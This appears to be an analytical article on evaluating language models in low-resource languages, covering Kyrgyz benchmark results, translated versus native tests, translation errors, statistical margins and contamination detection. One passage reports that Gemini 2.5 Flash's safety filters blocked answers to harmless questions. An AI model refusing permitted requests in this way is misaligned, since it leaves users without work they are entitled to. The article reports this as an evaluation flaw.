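The larger models did much better. Without examples, they averaged 72% in Kyrgyz history, 66% in Kyrgyz language, 46% in mathematics and 41% in Kyrgyz literature. Turatali and colleagues suggest that models do worse in Kyrgyz language and literature than in mathematics and physics because they have seen too little Kyrgyz text. Among the larger models, only the literature scores fit that explanation.

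The mathematics scores are surprisingly low. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 53% in mathematics, although it got 98% on the KyrgyzRC mathematics passages. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a slightly newer model, scored 96% in science and mathematics on UrduMMLU. The Kyrgyz prompt asked for only the option number, so the models may have had no room to work through a calculation. Some questions could also have lost a formula or a diagram when the team prepared the data, so the 53% probably doesn't measure how well Claude can do school mathematics in Kyrgyz.

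KyrgyzRC has the opposite problem, because some of its questions are too easy. Gemma 3 270M, the smallest model, scored 20.9% on the English MMLU subjects, no better than guessing. Yet it answered 75% of the questions correctly on both KyrgyzRC's literature and Wikipedia passages. A model this weak is unlikely to understand Kyrgyz literature, so it probably found the answers by matching words. The mathematics passages, on which it scored 28%, separate strong models from weak ones much better. The 12 larger models scored 64% to 98% on these, but 95% to 100% on the Wikipedia passages.

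### Do English rankings carry over to Kyrgyz?

Turatali and colleagues conclude that the models rank in broadly the same order in Kyrgyz as in English on WinoGrande and BoolQ, and to a lesser extent on MMLU. If this were true, developers could use English scores to choose a model for Kyrgyz. To check it, the table gives the rank correlation between the two languages for each test, based on the published zero-shot scores of the 14 open models.

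| Test | English scores | Kyrgyz scores | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects and KyrgyzMMLU | 21 to 76 | 26 to 32 | 0.87 |
| BoolQ | 0 to 85 | 38 to 59 | 0.45 |
| HellaSwag | 25 to 62 | 0 to 27 | 0.42 |
| WinoGrande | 50 to 71 | 48 to 52 | 0.19 |

The order is therefore close to the reverse of what the team describes. Model rankings carry over from English to Kyrgyz best on the exam questions, even though the Kyrgyz scores are close together, because a test with almost 8,000 questions can detect small differences. They hardly carry over on WinoGrande, where the top model in Kyrgyz, Qwen2.5 0.5B, came 12th of 14 in English.

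Every open model scored between 48% and 52% on the Kyrgyz WinoGrande, with or without examples, which is chance level for a test with two options. The larger models did little better, scoring 48% to 58% on 100 questions. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 51%, although it answered 95% of the Kyrgyz reading questions correctly. A model that reads Kyrgyz this well should be able to work out which noun fits a gap, so the translated test is probably at fault.

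The paper's example item shows one way this could happen. In the English sentence, a man never comes to the speaker's home, but the speaker always goes to his house "because the _ is smaller". The model must fill the gap with "home" or "house", and the answer would change if "smaller" became "larger". The Kyrgyz version has no gap and no comparison, and its last clause reads roughly "because small", so a Kyrgyz speaker couldn't be sure what the question was. An item on the dataset's page keeps its gap, so the mistake doesn't affect the whole test, but someone would have to check the data to find out how common it is.

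The BoolQ results have a different explanation. Some models seem to have given the same answer to every or almost every question. About 62% of the answers in the English BoolQ are "yes", and the Kyrgyz version uses the same answers, so always answering "no" would score about 38%. Without examples, three of the open models scored exactly 37.9%, and four more scored between 38.0% and 38.6%. Gemma 3 4B scored 62.1% with examples. Since 37.9 and 62.1 add up to 100, they are almost certainly the scores for always answering "no" and always answering "yes". None of the 14 models reached 62% without examples, so always answering "yes" would have beaten them all.

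The paper presents Qwen3 8B's rise from 39.2% to 76.9% as the largest gain from examples, but much of that gain came from the model no longer answering "no" almost every time. Its score with examples was only 15 points above the score for always answering "yes". Qwen2.5 0.5B gained 23 points with examples and still finished slightly below the score for always answering "yes".

The few-shot results offer some support for the team's conclusion. Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen2.5 7B were the top four models on BoolQ in English, and they came in the same order in Kyrgyz. The other ten all scored between 57% and 63% in Kyrgyz, so their order means very little.

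### HellaSwag and the plausibility shift

HellaSwag tests common sense about everyday events. In one item, a man writes in the snow on a car window while a woman in winter clothes smiles, and in the right ending he continues clearing the snow off his car. A language model wrote the wrong endings for the original English test, and many of them read oddly.

Turatali and colleagues argue that translation changes how natural the endings sound, which they call a plausibility shift. Suppose a wrong ending was the garbled "the man puts the car on a coat". A translator might take this for a mistake and write "the man puts on a coat", giving the scene two sensible endings. Translation can also make the right ending sound stiff. Kyrgyz may be especially prone to these problems because it expresses much of its grammar through strings of suffixes, as in "үйүмө" ("to my house"), from "үй" ("house"). A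 translation that follows the English word by word can lose the links that make one event follow naturally from another.

It is reasonable to suspect that translation made HellaSwag items ambiguous, but the scores are poor evidence for it. The open models scored between 38% and 62% in English, apart from Gemma 3 270M, and none exceeded 27% in Kyrgyz without examples. But GPT-5.1 scored 79% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 77% on the Kyrgyz version, and Claude reached 84% with examples. No model could have scored this high if translation had made most of the items ambiguous. The team did not run the larger models in English, so the gap between those models' scores in the two languages is unknown.

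Many of the low scores look like formatting failures. Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.2% and Qwen2.5 7B scored 10%, both far below chance. BLOOMZ-3B also scored far below chance on UrduMMLU when the scoring program couldn't read its replies. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0 on HellaSwag without examples, although it got 91% on the reading test. Three other models scored exactly 24.6%, which is probably the score for choosing the same option every time. Gemma 3 4B also scored 24.6% in English when it had examples, so this score is not specific to Kyrgyz.

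The team plans to write new HellaSwag-style items directly in Kyrgyz. An easier first step would be to ask Kyrgyz speakers to answer a few hundred of the translated items. If they scored far lower than English speakers do on the originals, the translation would be the problem.

### Gemma's fall from 82% to 0%

Gemma 3 4B's results on KyrgyzRC are the clearest failure in the paper. These are its scores, in percent:

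| Passages | Without examples | With five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Literature | 82 | 0 |
| News | 71 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 50 | 0 |
| Wikipedia | 78 | 100 |
| Average | 70 | 25 |

With solved examples in its prompt, the model most likely gave the same answer to all 400 questions, and that answer was right for every Wikipedia question and wrong for all the others. Random guessing would have scored about 25% on each type of passage, and adding examples can't have made the model forget how to read Kyrgyz literature. The model also failed in English, where its BoolQ score fell from 77% to 0% with examples.

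If so, the dataset also has a fault, because the correct option would have to be in the same position in all 100 Wikipedia questions. In the printed question about the khaganate, it is the first option. A model that tended to choose that position would score higher on the Wikipedia questions and lower elsewhere. This fits the results with examples, where 12 of the 14 open models improved on the Wikipedia passages and 12 got worse on the mathematics ones. Anyone who downloads the data can check by counting how often the correct answer appears in each position.

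A failure like this can distort a leaderboard. Gemma 3 4B had the highest average of the 14 open models without examples, at 44.8%. With examples, it averaged 40.1% and dropped to 12th, behind Gemma 3 270M, a model about 15 times smaller. It would have come fourth if it had kept its zero-shot score on the reading test. A developer who saw only the few-shot averages would probably reject the model that ranked first without examples, and couldn't tell from those averages that one test caused most of its fall in the ranking.

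Larger models also had problems. Claude 4.5 Haiku's score on KyrgyzRC fell from 91% without examples to 70.5% with them, while its KyrgyzMMLU score rose by three points. Gemini 2.5 Flash's safety filters blocked answers to some harmless questions, and the model scored 4% on TruthfulQA without examples. The paper marks Gemini's results with a warning.

Turatali and colleagues did exclude one test from the paper because of such problems. They had translated GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in which the model must write the exact number, but couldn't separate mathematical ability from the format of the answers. On the project's results page, *Kyrgyz LLM Evaluation Dataset*, 13 of the 14 open models scored exactly 0.7% on GSM8K without examples, while Qwen3 8B scored 60% with them. The repeated scores on BoolQ and HellaSwag are a similar warning, but those tests stayed in the averages.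 Hugging Face's Armenian suite, *ArmBench-LLM 1.0*, was stricter and left Claude 4.5 and 4.6 off its leaderboard because their scores were unreliable.

Turatali and colleagues recommend stricter instructions about answer format and a better program for reading replies. They also suggest scoring models by the probabilities they assign to the answer options, which would remove most format failures but isn't possible for many commercial models.

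### Are there newer scores?

The newest models in the paper date from late 2025, and no results for the leading models of 2026 seem to be public. The project's results page lists the same 14 open models.

A Kyrgyz company has published scores for its own model, but they are hard to compare with those from KyrgyzLLM-Bench. According to Akchabar's *Kyrgyzstan has introduced its first world-class national language model, AiRUN* (2025), AiRUN scored 67.6% on HellaSwag and 90.5% on BoolQ, and foreign models scored between 53% and 86% on the company's tests. The article names Gemma and Qwen among those models, and the small versions of both scored about 25% or less on the Kyrgyz HellaSwag in KyrgyzLLM-Bench. The company may have tested larger versions, or used different translations or a different scoring method.

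Developers can run the suite because the team has released the data and added the tests to Lighteval, a free testing program. The data may need checking first, since some questions may appear more than once. The public collection, *kyrgyzLLM_bench* (TTimur, 2025), lists about 15,800 rows for KyrgyzMMLU and 880 for KyrgyzRC, roughly twice the number of questions in the paper. KyrgyzMMLU's licence rules out commercial use. For KyrgyzRC, the paper gives a licence that allows commercial use, but Mozilla Data Collective lists one that doesn't.

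## Does a translated test measure the same thing as a native one?

Most test data in languages other than English is translated from English. In the audit by Uppadhyay and colleagues, 56% of dataset-language pairs are translations, 36% are native and 8% are partly adapted. Yet more of the 242 datasets are original (128, or 53%) than translated from English (85, or 35%). The two counts differ because a translated dataset covers about 16 languages on average, compared with about seven for an original one.

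About 20% of the pairs for class 0 languages, which have the least data, are native, compared with about 40% for class 5 languages, which have the most. The audit has 178 pairs for its 67 class 0 languages, so about 36 pairs are native and at least about 31 of those languages have no native test. Sub-Saharan Africa has the highest native share of any region. Uppadhyay and colleagues credit this partly to IrokoBench, although IrokoBench is a translated benchmark.

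A developer working in a low-resource language therefore often has only a translated test, if any, and needs to know how far to trust its scores. One way to check is to run the same models on translated and native tests in languages that have both, and see whether the results lead to the same conclusions.

### Do the two kinds of test rank models alike?

*Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) compared translated and native tests in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian to measure proxy validity, the degree to which a score on one benchmark can stand in for a score on another. The translated test was always MMLU, with about 2,800 questions per language translated from English by DeepL. The native tests came from six sources, one of which, INCLUDE, has separate Estonian and Lithuanian parts, so there were seven pairings. The paper evaluated 29 open models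 with between 360 million and 123 billion parameters.

The team compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is based on whether two tests put the same model ahead in each possible pair of models. With 29 models, there are 406 pairs. Tau is the number of pairs ranked in the same order by both tests, minus the number ranked in opposite orders, divided by the total. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. A tau of 0.89 means that both tests ranked about 384 of the 406 pairs in the same order, and a tau of 0.51 means about 307.

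| Native test | Content | Questions | Share needing local knowledge | Tau | Top 5 in common | Top 3 in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (Swedish) | University entrance and medical licensing exams | 545 | 14% | 0.89 | 5 | 1 |
| Exam-ET (Estonian) | National school exams | 1,614 | 45% | 0.88 | 5 | 2 |
| INCLUDE (Lithuanian) | Local exams | 534 | 69% | 0.87 | 5 | 1 |
| NRK-Quiz (Norwegian) | Quizzes from the public broadcaster | 3,600 | 86% | 0.85 | 4 | 1 |
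| Danish Citizen Test | Citizenship and residence exams | 668 | 95% | 0.82 | 3 | 1 |
| INCLUDE (Estonian) | Local exams | 224 | 17% | 0.72 | 3 | 2 |
| SwedishFacts | Open questions on Swedish people and events | 1,292 | 98% | 0.51 | 3 | 1 |

GPT-5.2 labelled the questions for local knowledge. Its labels matched the majority label of three human annotators on 91% of a 500-question sample. Most of its errors were questions wrongly labelled as local, so the shares in the table may be slightly too high.

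In six of the seven pairings, the translated and native tests ranked the models similarly. But in five of the seven, they shared only one of their top three models. A developer who relied on the translated test would usually have got a good shortlist, but could easily have picked a different model as the best. The top models may have scored so close together that their order was partly due to chance on both tests.

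The high tau values are also less impressive than they look, because the models differed so much in strength. Seven had under two billion parameters and seven had at least 70 billion, and almost any test would rank most of the large models above the small ones.

### Does the translated score add anything?

Thellmann and colleagues therefore asked whether the translated score helps to predict the native score once you already know how large a model is and how well it reads the language. They first fitted a formula that predicts each model's native score from the logarithm of its parameter count and its Belebele score in the same language. Then they added the translated MMLU score to the formula:

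native score ≈ *a* + *b* × log(size) + *c* × Belebele + *d* × translated MMLU

R² is the share of the differences between models' native scores that the formula explains. If R² hardly rises when the last term, the translated score, is added, the translated test adds little information beyond size and reading skill. The table's fourth column, calculated from the published figures, gives the share of the differences left unexplained by size and reading skill that the translated score explained.

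| Native test | R² without translated MMLU | R² with it | Share of the rest explained | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov | 86% | 98% | 89% | Robust |
| INCLUDE (Lithuanian) | 89% | 97% | 69% | Robust |
| NRK-Quiz | 93% | 98% | 62% | Robust |
| Exam-ET | 95% | 98% | 53% | Robust |
| INCLUDE (Estonian) | 82% | 88% | 32% | Marginal |
| Danish Citizen Test | 95% | 96% | 18% | Marginal |
| SwedishFacts | 35% | 39% | 5% | Null |

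The 5% for SwedishFacts is about what chance would produce, since with 29 models a column of random numbers would explain roughly 4% of the remaining variation on average. By contrast, the translated MMLU explained nearly all the variation in Swedish exam scores that model size and Belebele did not.

The team called an effect robust if it was statistically significant and remained so when they left out any one of the 17 model families. The Danish result was no longer significant when they left out Llama, Qwen or Cohere, nor was the Estonian INCLUDE result when they left out Qwen. Either result could therefore depend heavily on one model family.

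Belebele, a reading test, is also translated, so the regression included a translated test before MMLU was added. For the Estonian school exams, model size and Belebele already accounted for 95% of the differences between models. The regression is therefore a strict test of translated MMLU, and its results probably understate how much translated tests as a group can show.

When the team added each model's English MMLU score to the formula, the translated score still made a significant difference in every pairing except SwedishFacts. In those pairings, the translated score reflected more than how well a model knows MMLU in English, so the translated version was worth running even when the English score was available.

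Thellmann and colleagues conclude that a translated test works best where its subjects overlap with those of the native one. About 85% of the Skolprov questions, most of them medical, fit MMLU's subjects, as do 70% of the Estonian exam questions. But the Norwegian quiz is 86% local and still gave a robust result, while the Estonian part of INCLUDE is only 17% local and gave a marginal one. The Estonian part has just 224 questions, so each model's score has a margin of error of about six points, which alone could weaken the match.

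SwedishFacts is the most local of the tests and the only one in which models write an answer instead of choosing one. The Danish citizenship test is nearly as local but multiple-choice, and its tau was much higher, which suggests that the format matters. The Danish test also had the weakest regression result of the six multiple-choice tests, which suggests that local content matters as well. Separating the effects of format and local content would require an open-ended test of general knowledge or a multiple-choice version of SwedishFacts.

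The study also used one translation system and covered five northern European languages, all official languages that DeepL supports. It did not test any of the leading commercial models.

### How many errors does translation add?

Four of the five translated exams in that comparison come from EU20, a suite of five English benchmarks that DeepL translated into 20 official EU languages. *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (Thellmann, Stadler and Färber, 2026) checked the whole suite in April. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Large each marked errors in the translations, and the paper counted an error only if at least two of them had marked one of that kind. Major errors are those that damage the meaning.

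| English source | Items with a mistranslation, per 1,000, across the 20 languages | Share of those errors that are major | Items with no error of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | About 90 to 250 | 74% | 73% |
| MMLU | About 150 to 322 | 82% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA | 146 to 303 | 75% | 65% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | About 170 to 347 | 83% | 57% |
| HellaSwag | Up to 744 | 88% | 19% |

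HellaSwag was translated worst by far, with mistranslation rates of 744 per 1,000 in Latvian, 693 in Bulgarian and 691 in Romanian. Its items are long, typically 112 to 183 words in translation compared with 27 to 44 for ARC, and longer items tended to be translated worse. Its answer options are often sentence fragments, which seem to confuse DeepL. For 327 of the 10,042 English items, the translation into at least one language had an empty answer option. The Kyrgyz HellaSwag, whose scores were hard to interpret, is a translation of the same test.

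Differences between languages were smaller. The team also used xCOMET, a program that scores translations from 0 to 1. Typical scores were 0.87 to 0.88 for German, Danish and Swedish, about 0.77 for Greek and Estonian, and 0.75 for Latvian.

The structural checks found a problem with the worked examples in ARC. The translated versions used a mix of easy and hard examples, while the English version used examples that matched the difficulty of the question being tested. A gap in few-shot scores between English and another language could therefore come partly from the examples. The team has released a corrected version of the suite.

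The error rates are rough. In a May follow-up, *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) had professional translators mark the errors in 225 EU20 items in nine languages. GPT-5.2 scored 0.55 for agreement with the translators, where 1 is perfect, but the three models from the April study scored only 0.23, 0.15 and 0.13. Those three often marked different words or missed the error. The order of the tests is more reliable than the exact rates, because xCOMET also put ARC first and HellaSwag last.

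xCOMET has its own bias. On 2,378 MMLU questions in German, Spanish, French, Italian and Romanian, it rated DeepL's raw output above the Global-MMLU versions, which people had at least partly corrected, in all five languages. It may simply prefer the kind of wording that machines produce.

Some of the translation errors in the May study change the meaning of a question. In one MMLU question in French, the answer "wrong", meaning immoral, became "faux", meaning untrue. In a Danish science question, a shorter stopping distance became a shorter stopping time. In a Slovenian mathematics problem, feet became metres, which spoils the calculation. Other errors were already in the English. One ARC question has "terrestrial plants" where it must mean "planets", and the mistake remains in the German version.

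A model was about 6 to 8 percentage points less likely to answer an item correctly if the translation had an error, after the team controlled for faults in the English original and for whether the model got the English version right. If the April rates for MMLU are about right, errors would lower a model's total score by roughly one to two and a half points. Thellmann and colleagues estimated that without the errors, models' scores would rise but their ranking would barely change. Translation errors therefore matter more when comparing a model's Latvian score with its English score than when comparing two models in Latvian.

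### Translationese

Even an error-free translation can contain translationese, such as English word order or literal versions of idioms, which can raise or lower scores. Translationese makes some questions harder to follow, but a model trained on translated text may handle it better than natural writing. Thellmann and colleagues cite ChaeHun Park and colleagues (2024), who found evidence that such models learn to exploit traces of translation and then score higher on tests that contain the same traces.

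*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a case study of Icelandic, argues that such inflated scores are a bigger problem in small languages, because these languages have few texts and few tests, so each benchmark has more influence on how developers tune their models. If the only test is translated, developers may end up tuning models for translated text.

### Whose knowledge do the questions test?

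Even a perfect translation keeps the original's subject matter. Of the Global-MMLU questions that Singh and colleagues labelled as tied to a particular region, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe. About 74% of the questions on Western culture required knowledge of the United States. Only 1.1% of the culture labels were for African cultures and 1.3% for Latin American ones.

To see whether culturally sensitive questions affect the ranking of models, Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models on the whole labelled sample, then on its culturally neutral and culturally sensitive questions separately. Compared with the ranking on the whole sample, the neutral questions produced an average of 3.4 changes of rank per language and the sensitive ones 5.7. Part of the difference must be due to chance, because the sample has 2,058 neutral questions but only 792 sensitive ones, and a shorter test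 gives a less stable ranking.

Model rankings changed much less in the October study, which compared the two kinds of question within each translated MMLU, using equal numbers of each. Tau was between 0.91 and 0.94 in every language. The most likely reason for the difference is the choice of models. Singh and colleagues compared models known for their multilingual ability, where small differences can change the order, while the October study included models of very different sizes.

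Both results are about American and European content. Dropping the culturally sensitive questions from a Swahili MMLU makes it a fairer test of Swahili, but it still doesn't test what the model knows about Kenya or Tanzania.

*MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) tests local knowledge with 500 questions in each of 31 languages, collected separately for each language so that they would matter to its speakers. Human translators also translated the English questions into the other 30 languages, and the questions in those languages into English. For the best of the 11 models tested, scores on local questions and on questions translated from English could differ by more than 20 points, and some languages looked much harder or easier depending on the set used. Since people did the translating, machine translation errors can't explain the gap, which is also roughly ten times the loss that translation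 errors seem to cause in the EU20 version of MMLU.

### Local questions in the local language and in English

If a model does badly on local questions in Nepali, it may not know the facts, or it may know them but read Nepali poorly. *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these causes by giving about 80 models two sets of multiple-choice questions in 13 languages, with every question asked in both the local language and English. The general questions were culturally neutral ones from Global-MMLU. The local questions came from regional exams, including GreekMMLU, which some of the same researchers had built, and native speakers kept only those tied to the culture.

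The two sets differ in difficulty, so raw scores can't be compared between them. The team used a standard model from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between ability and difficulty:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Each question has the same difficulty in every language, and each model has a separate ability for each combination of question set and language. The table shows ability in the local language minus ability in English. Negative numbers mean the model did better in English.

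| Languages | General questions | Local questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

If a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly in English, a gap of −1.22 lowers its chance to about 41% for a general question in Telugu or Nepali. For a local question, a gap of −0.27 lowers it to about 64%. The gap was more negative for general questions than for local ones in 98% of combinations of model and language.

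Zhang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that models recall local knowledge more easily in the local language, but that weak command of the language hides the advantage. On this view, a low score on a translated general exam exaggerates how badly a model will handle local questions in the same language. The commercial models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) had the smallest language handicap and answered most of the local questions better in the local language than in English.

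Translation is another possible explanation for the difference. The general questions were translated from English into the local language, and the local questions from the local language into English. If translation makes questions harder, the study's method will show an advantage for local languages on local questions even if models' knowledge is not tied to any language. The risk is greatest for Nepali, because the Nepali part of Global-MMLU is entirely machine-translated. Errors at the rate found in EU20 would explain only a small part of the difference, but translation can also lose names, technical terms and wordplay without producing an outright error.

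The study also shows what a translated test may miss about locally adapted models. Three models adapted to Greek or Polish had a larger advantage on local questions than general models did in the same languages, while two adapted to Persian or Arabic had a slightly smaller advantage. All five had a smaller language handicap than the general models on the general questions. A translated exam could detect that improvement in language, but only native questions could show which models had also gained local knowledge.

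### When a translated test is enough

Translating a test is cheap, as the cost of IrokoBench's inference items showed. It also gives every language the same items, so testers can compare a model's scores across languages, which they can't do with school exams from different countries.

Native tests also have faults. Models can answer some questions in the Kyrgyz reading test by matching words, and the Estonian part of INCLUDE is too short to rank models reliably. A well-checked translation of a good test can be more useful than a weak native one.

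The October results suggest that a translated test is enough for drawing up a shortlist of models if the intended use depends on knowledge that the English original also covers, such as school science, mathematics or medicine, and if a fluent reader has checked a sample of the items. A sample of 100 would be enough to distinguish a test in which one item in ten is faulty from one in which seven in ten are. Native questions are needed for choosing between models with similar scores, for judging how well a model would do in absolute terms, and for any use that depends on local law, history or customs.

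Nobody has tested this rule in the languages with the least data, where developers rely on translated tests the most. It will probably work less well there, because machine translation is worse and so a larger share of the items will probably be faulty. Models also tend to score close to chance in those languages, so luck would decide much of the ranking on both tests. The nearest evidence comes from Sara Rajaee and colleagues (2025), who machine-translated four tests into 198 languages. According to Thellmann and colleagues, the results were broadly similar to those from human translations. This comparison did not include native tests.

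Kyrgyz would be a good place to start because it already has both a native exam, KyrgyzMMLU, and a machine-translated one in Global-MMLU. Running the same two or three dozen models on both would be a first test of whether they measure the same thing in a class 1 language.

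## How far can a score in a low-resource language be trusted?

A score can mislead even if native speakers wrote every question. The test may be too short to separate luck from skill, the model may have trained on the questions, and good answers may be scored as wrong. These problems tend to be worse in low-resource languages, because the tests are shorter and fewer people can check them.

### The error margin on one score

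The questions in a benchmark are a sample of all those its builders could have asked, and another set, just as good, would have given a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas for how different. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* independent questions correctly, the 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

A score of 75% on 400 items has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 400) = 0.042, or about 4 points either way. For 60% on 100 items, the margin is about 10 points, so the model's true accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

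The gap between two models has a larger margin than either score, because luck affects both. If the models answered different items, or if you have only their published totals, the margin on the gap is

√(margin₁² + margin₂²)

which is about 1.4 times the margin on one score when the two margins are equal. The table applies both formulas to models that score about 75%. All figures are in percentage points.

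| Benchmark | Items per language | Margin on one score | Margin on the gap between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global PIQA | About 100 | 8.5 | 12.0 |
| SIB-200 | 204 | 5.9 | 8.4 |
| AfriMGSM | 250 | 5.4 | 7.6 |
| Global-MMLU, short edition | 400 | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| Belebele | 900 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| KyrgyzMMLU | 7,977 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

On SIB-200, for example, published scores of 75% and 68% don't show that one model is better than the other.

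These margins are too small if the questions come in related groups. MultiWikiQA has several questions on each Wikipedia article, and a model that misreads the article will probably miss more than one of them. Miller measured this effect on English reading tests. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct margin was three times the simple formula's, while on another test it was only 10% larger.

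Averages over several languages have the same weakness. On MGSM, which consists of 250 school mathematics problems translated into ten languages, the correct margin of error was 1.9 times the simple one. AfriMGSM has 250 problems in each of 17 African languages, so an average over all of them uses 4,250 answers to only 250 different problems.

### Detecting a small gain

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model and its score rises from 70% to 72%. The number of items needed to show that such a gain is real is

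*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it exists. For accuracies of 0.70 and 0.72, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4116 / 0.0004, or about 8,000 items for each model, which is about nine times as many as Belebele has in each language.

This calculation assumes that each model answers its own separate set of items. If both models answer the same items, a hard set lowers both scores, and much of the luck cancels out. The comparison then depends only on the items where the two models differ. Suppose that out of every 100 items, the new model alone gets six right, the old model alone gets four right, and the models agree on the other 90. The gain is still 2 points, but about 2,000 items are enough to detect it. Developers who compare a fine-tuned model with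 its original benefit most from this method, because the two usually agree on most items, but they need the result for each item, not only the totals.

Unrelated models agree less often. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb, when both models answer the same questions once, the margin of error on the gap between their scores is about as large as the margin on one score. By this rule, the 8,000 items needed fall to about 4,000, and a gap of 6 points on SIB-200 is roughly the smallest that luck is unlikely to explain.

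Scores also vary by chance because a model's answers change from one run to the next. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a program for calculating error margins, two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two rival models. Averaging several runs removes much of this variation. Wang gives the example of an English programming test with 164 items and a model that gets half right. To be distinguishable from chance, a gap between two models has to be about 11 points if they answer separate items once, 8 points if they answer the same items once, and 2 to 4 points if they answer the same items many times.

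This helps languages with short tests, since repeated runs need only computing time while new items need fluent speakers. SEA-HELM sensibly runs each model eight times. But repetition doesn't make the questions more representative, so a model can be reliably better on 164 items that happen to suit it.

### What contamination does to a score

Contamination means that test items, or translations of them, were in a model's training data. The clearest multilingual case is BLOOMZ, whose training data included FLORES. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested it with BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one. BLOOMZ scored between 40 and 90 when translating FLORES sentences into eight languages, including Tamil, Odia and Malayalam. On two other sets of text, its translations from English into those three languages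 scored close to zero, which shows that it had memorised the FLORES sentences and could not translate into those languages.

BLOOMZ could often recall the right Tamil sentence even when the source text was a rough paraphrase. It also scored above 10 when translating from Ewe and Māori, which it was not trained on, into a few other languages. Names of people and places in a sentence seem to have been enough to trigger some of the memorised translations. One contaminated language can therefore inflate the scores for many language pairs.

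Contamination in exam benchmarks can also carry over from one language to another. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, trained four small open models on Arabic translations of MMLU's test questions, then tested them on the English originals. All four scored higher as the amount of Arabic material grew. Mistral 7B rose from 57.7% to 69.0% and Llama 3.2 1B from 33.2% to 43.1%, while Qwen 3 1.7B gained only 3 points. Two standard detection methods, which look for traces of the English wording, mostly missed the contamination.

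Test questions probably also leak from English into other languages, since far more copies of MMLU are online in English than in any other language. A model that has memorised the English questions could score well on a Swahili translation if it reads enough Swahili to recognise them. It would gain little from memorisation in a language it barely reads.

### How STAMP and the Data Contamination Quiz work

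Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to infer contamination from a model's behaviour. Uppadhyay and colleagues used two methods in their October audit.

Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, designed STAMP for people who are about to publish a dataset. It works in four steps:

1. A language model rephrases every item several times. Each time, a different secret key makes the model favour a different random selection of words, which leaves a faint pattern, or watermark, in the text.
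2. The publisher releases one version and keeps the others private.
3. Later, a tester measures how probable the model under suspicion finds each public item and its private versions.
4. A statistical test checks whether the model finds the public items more probable on average.

The versions differ only in their random patterns, so a model that has never seen the dataset should assign them similar probabilities. Rastogi and colleagues added four watermarked tests to a small model's training text, each making up less than 0.001% of the total. STAMP detected all four and raised no false alarms on models that hadn't seen them. The method needs the probabilities that a model assigns to each word, which many commercial models don't supply.

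*Data Contamination Quiz* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) tests for memorisation using only the model's answers. The model is shown an original item, three copies with some words replaced by synonyms, and the option "none of these". In one example, a hotel chain "is investing" £35 million in the original and "allocating" or "spending" it in the copies. A model that picks the original far more often than chance has probably memorised it.

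Models also tend to favour certain positions, such as option A. The quiz therefore starts with a round that contains only altered copies, to find the positions that the model rarely picks, and then puts the originals there. Suppose a model picks B 8% of the time in the first round and 40% of the time when B is the original. The top estimate is 40%, and the bottom one corrects for luck:

(0.40 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.08) = 0.35

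### What the 2026 audit found

Uppadhyay and colleagues tested seven open models released between July 2024 and February 2026, the largest with 32 billion parameters. The STAMP column shows the share of model-language pairs (one model tested on one language's part of a dataset) that the method flagged. The quiz column shows the average share of originals the models recognised, based on the top estimate.

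| Dataset | STAMP | Quiz |
|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X (do two sentences mean the same?) | 67.9% | 32.6% |
| MGSM | 45.5% | 30.9% |
| AfriMGSM | 21.0% | 18.4% |
| IndicParam | 4.3% | 14.7% |
| MMMLU | 2.0% | 19.6% |
| Global-MMLU | 1.7% | 17.5% |
| FLORES | 1.2% | Not run |
| INCLUDE | 1.0% | 18.8% |
| MILU | 0.0% | 21.7% |
| Expected with no contamination | 5% | About 20% |

Both methods flag PAWS-X and MGSM, so scores on these two deserve the least trust, though the PAWS-X figure comes from only 28 pairs. In the AfriMGSM quiz, models recognised 45.7% of the English originals but only 15.3% of the African-language versions.

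Uppadhyay and colleagues' results are weak evidence for their conclusion that newer datasets are much cleaner, though it may be true. Four of the seven models came out by December 2024, when MILU, INCLUDE and Global-MMLU were at most about a month old, so their training data was almost certainly complete before the tests came out. We can therefore infer little from the low contamination rates about models trained in 2026, because the tests have had two years to spread into their training data.

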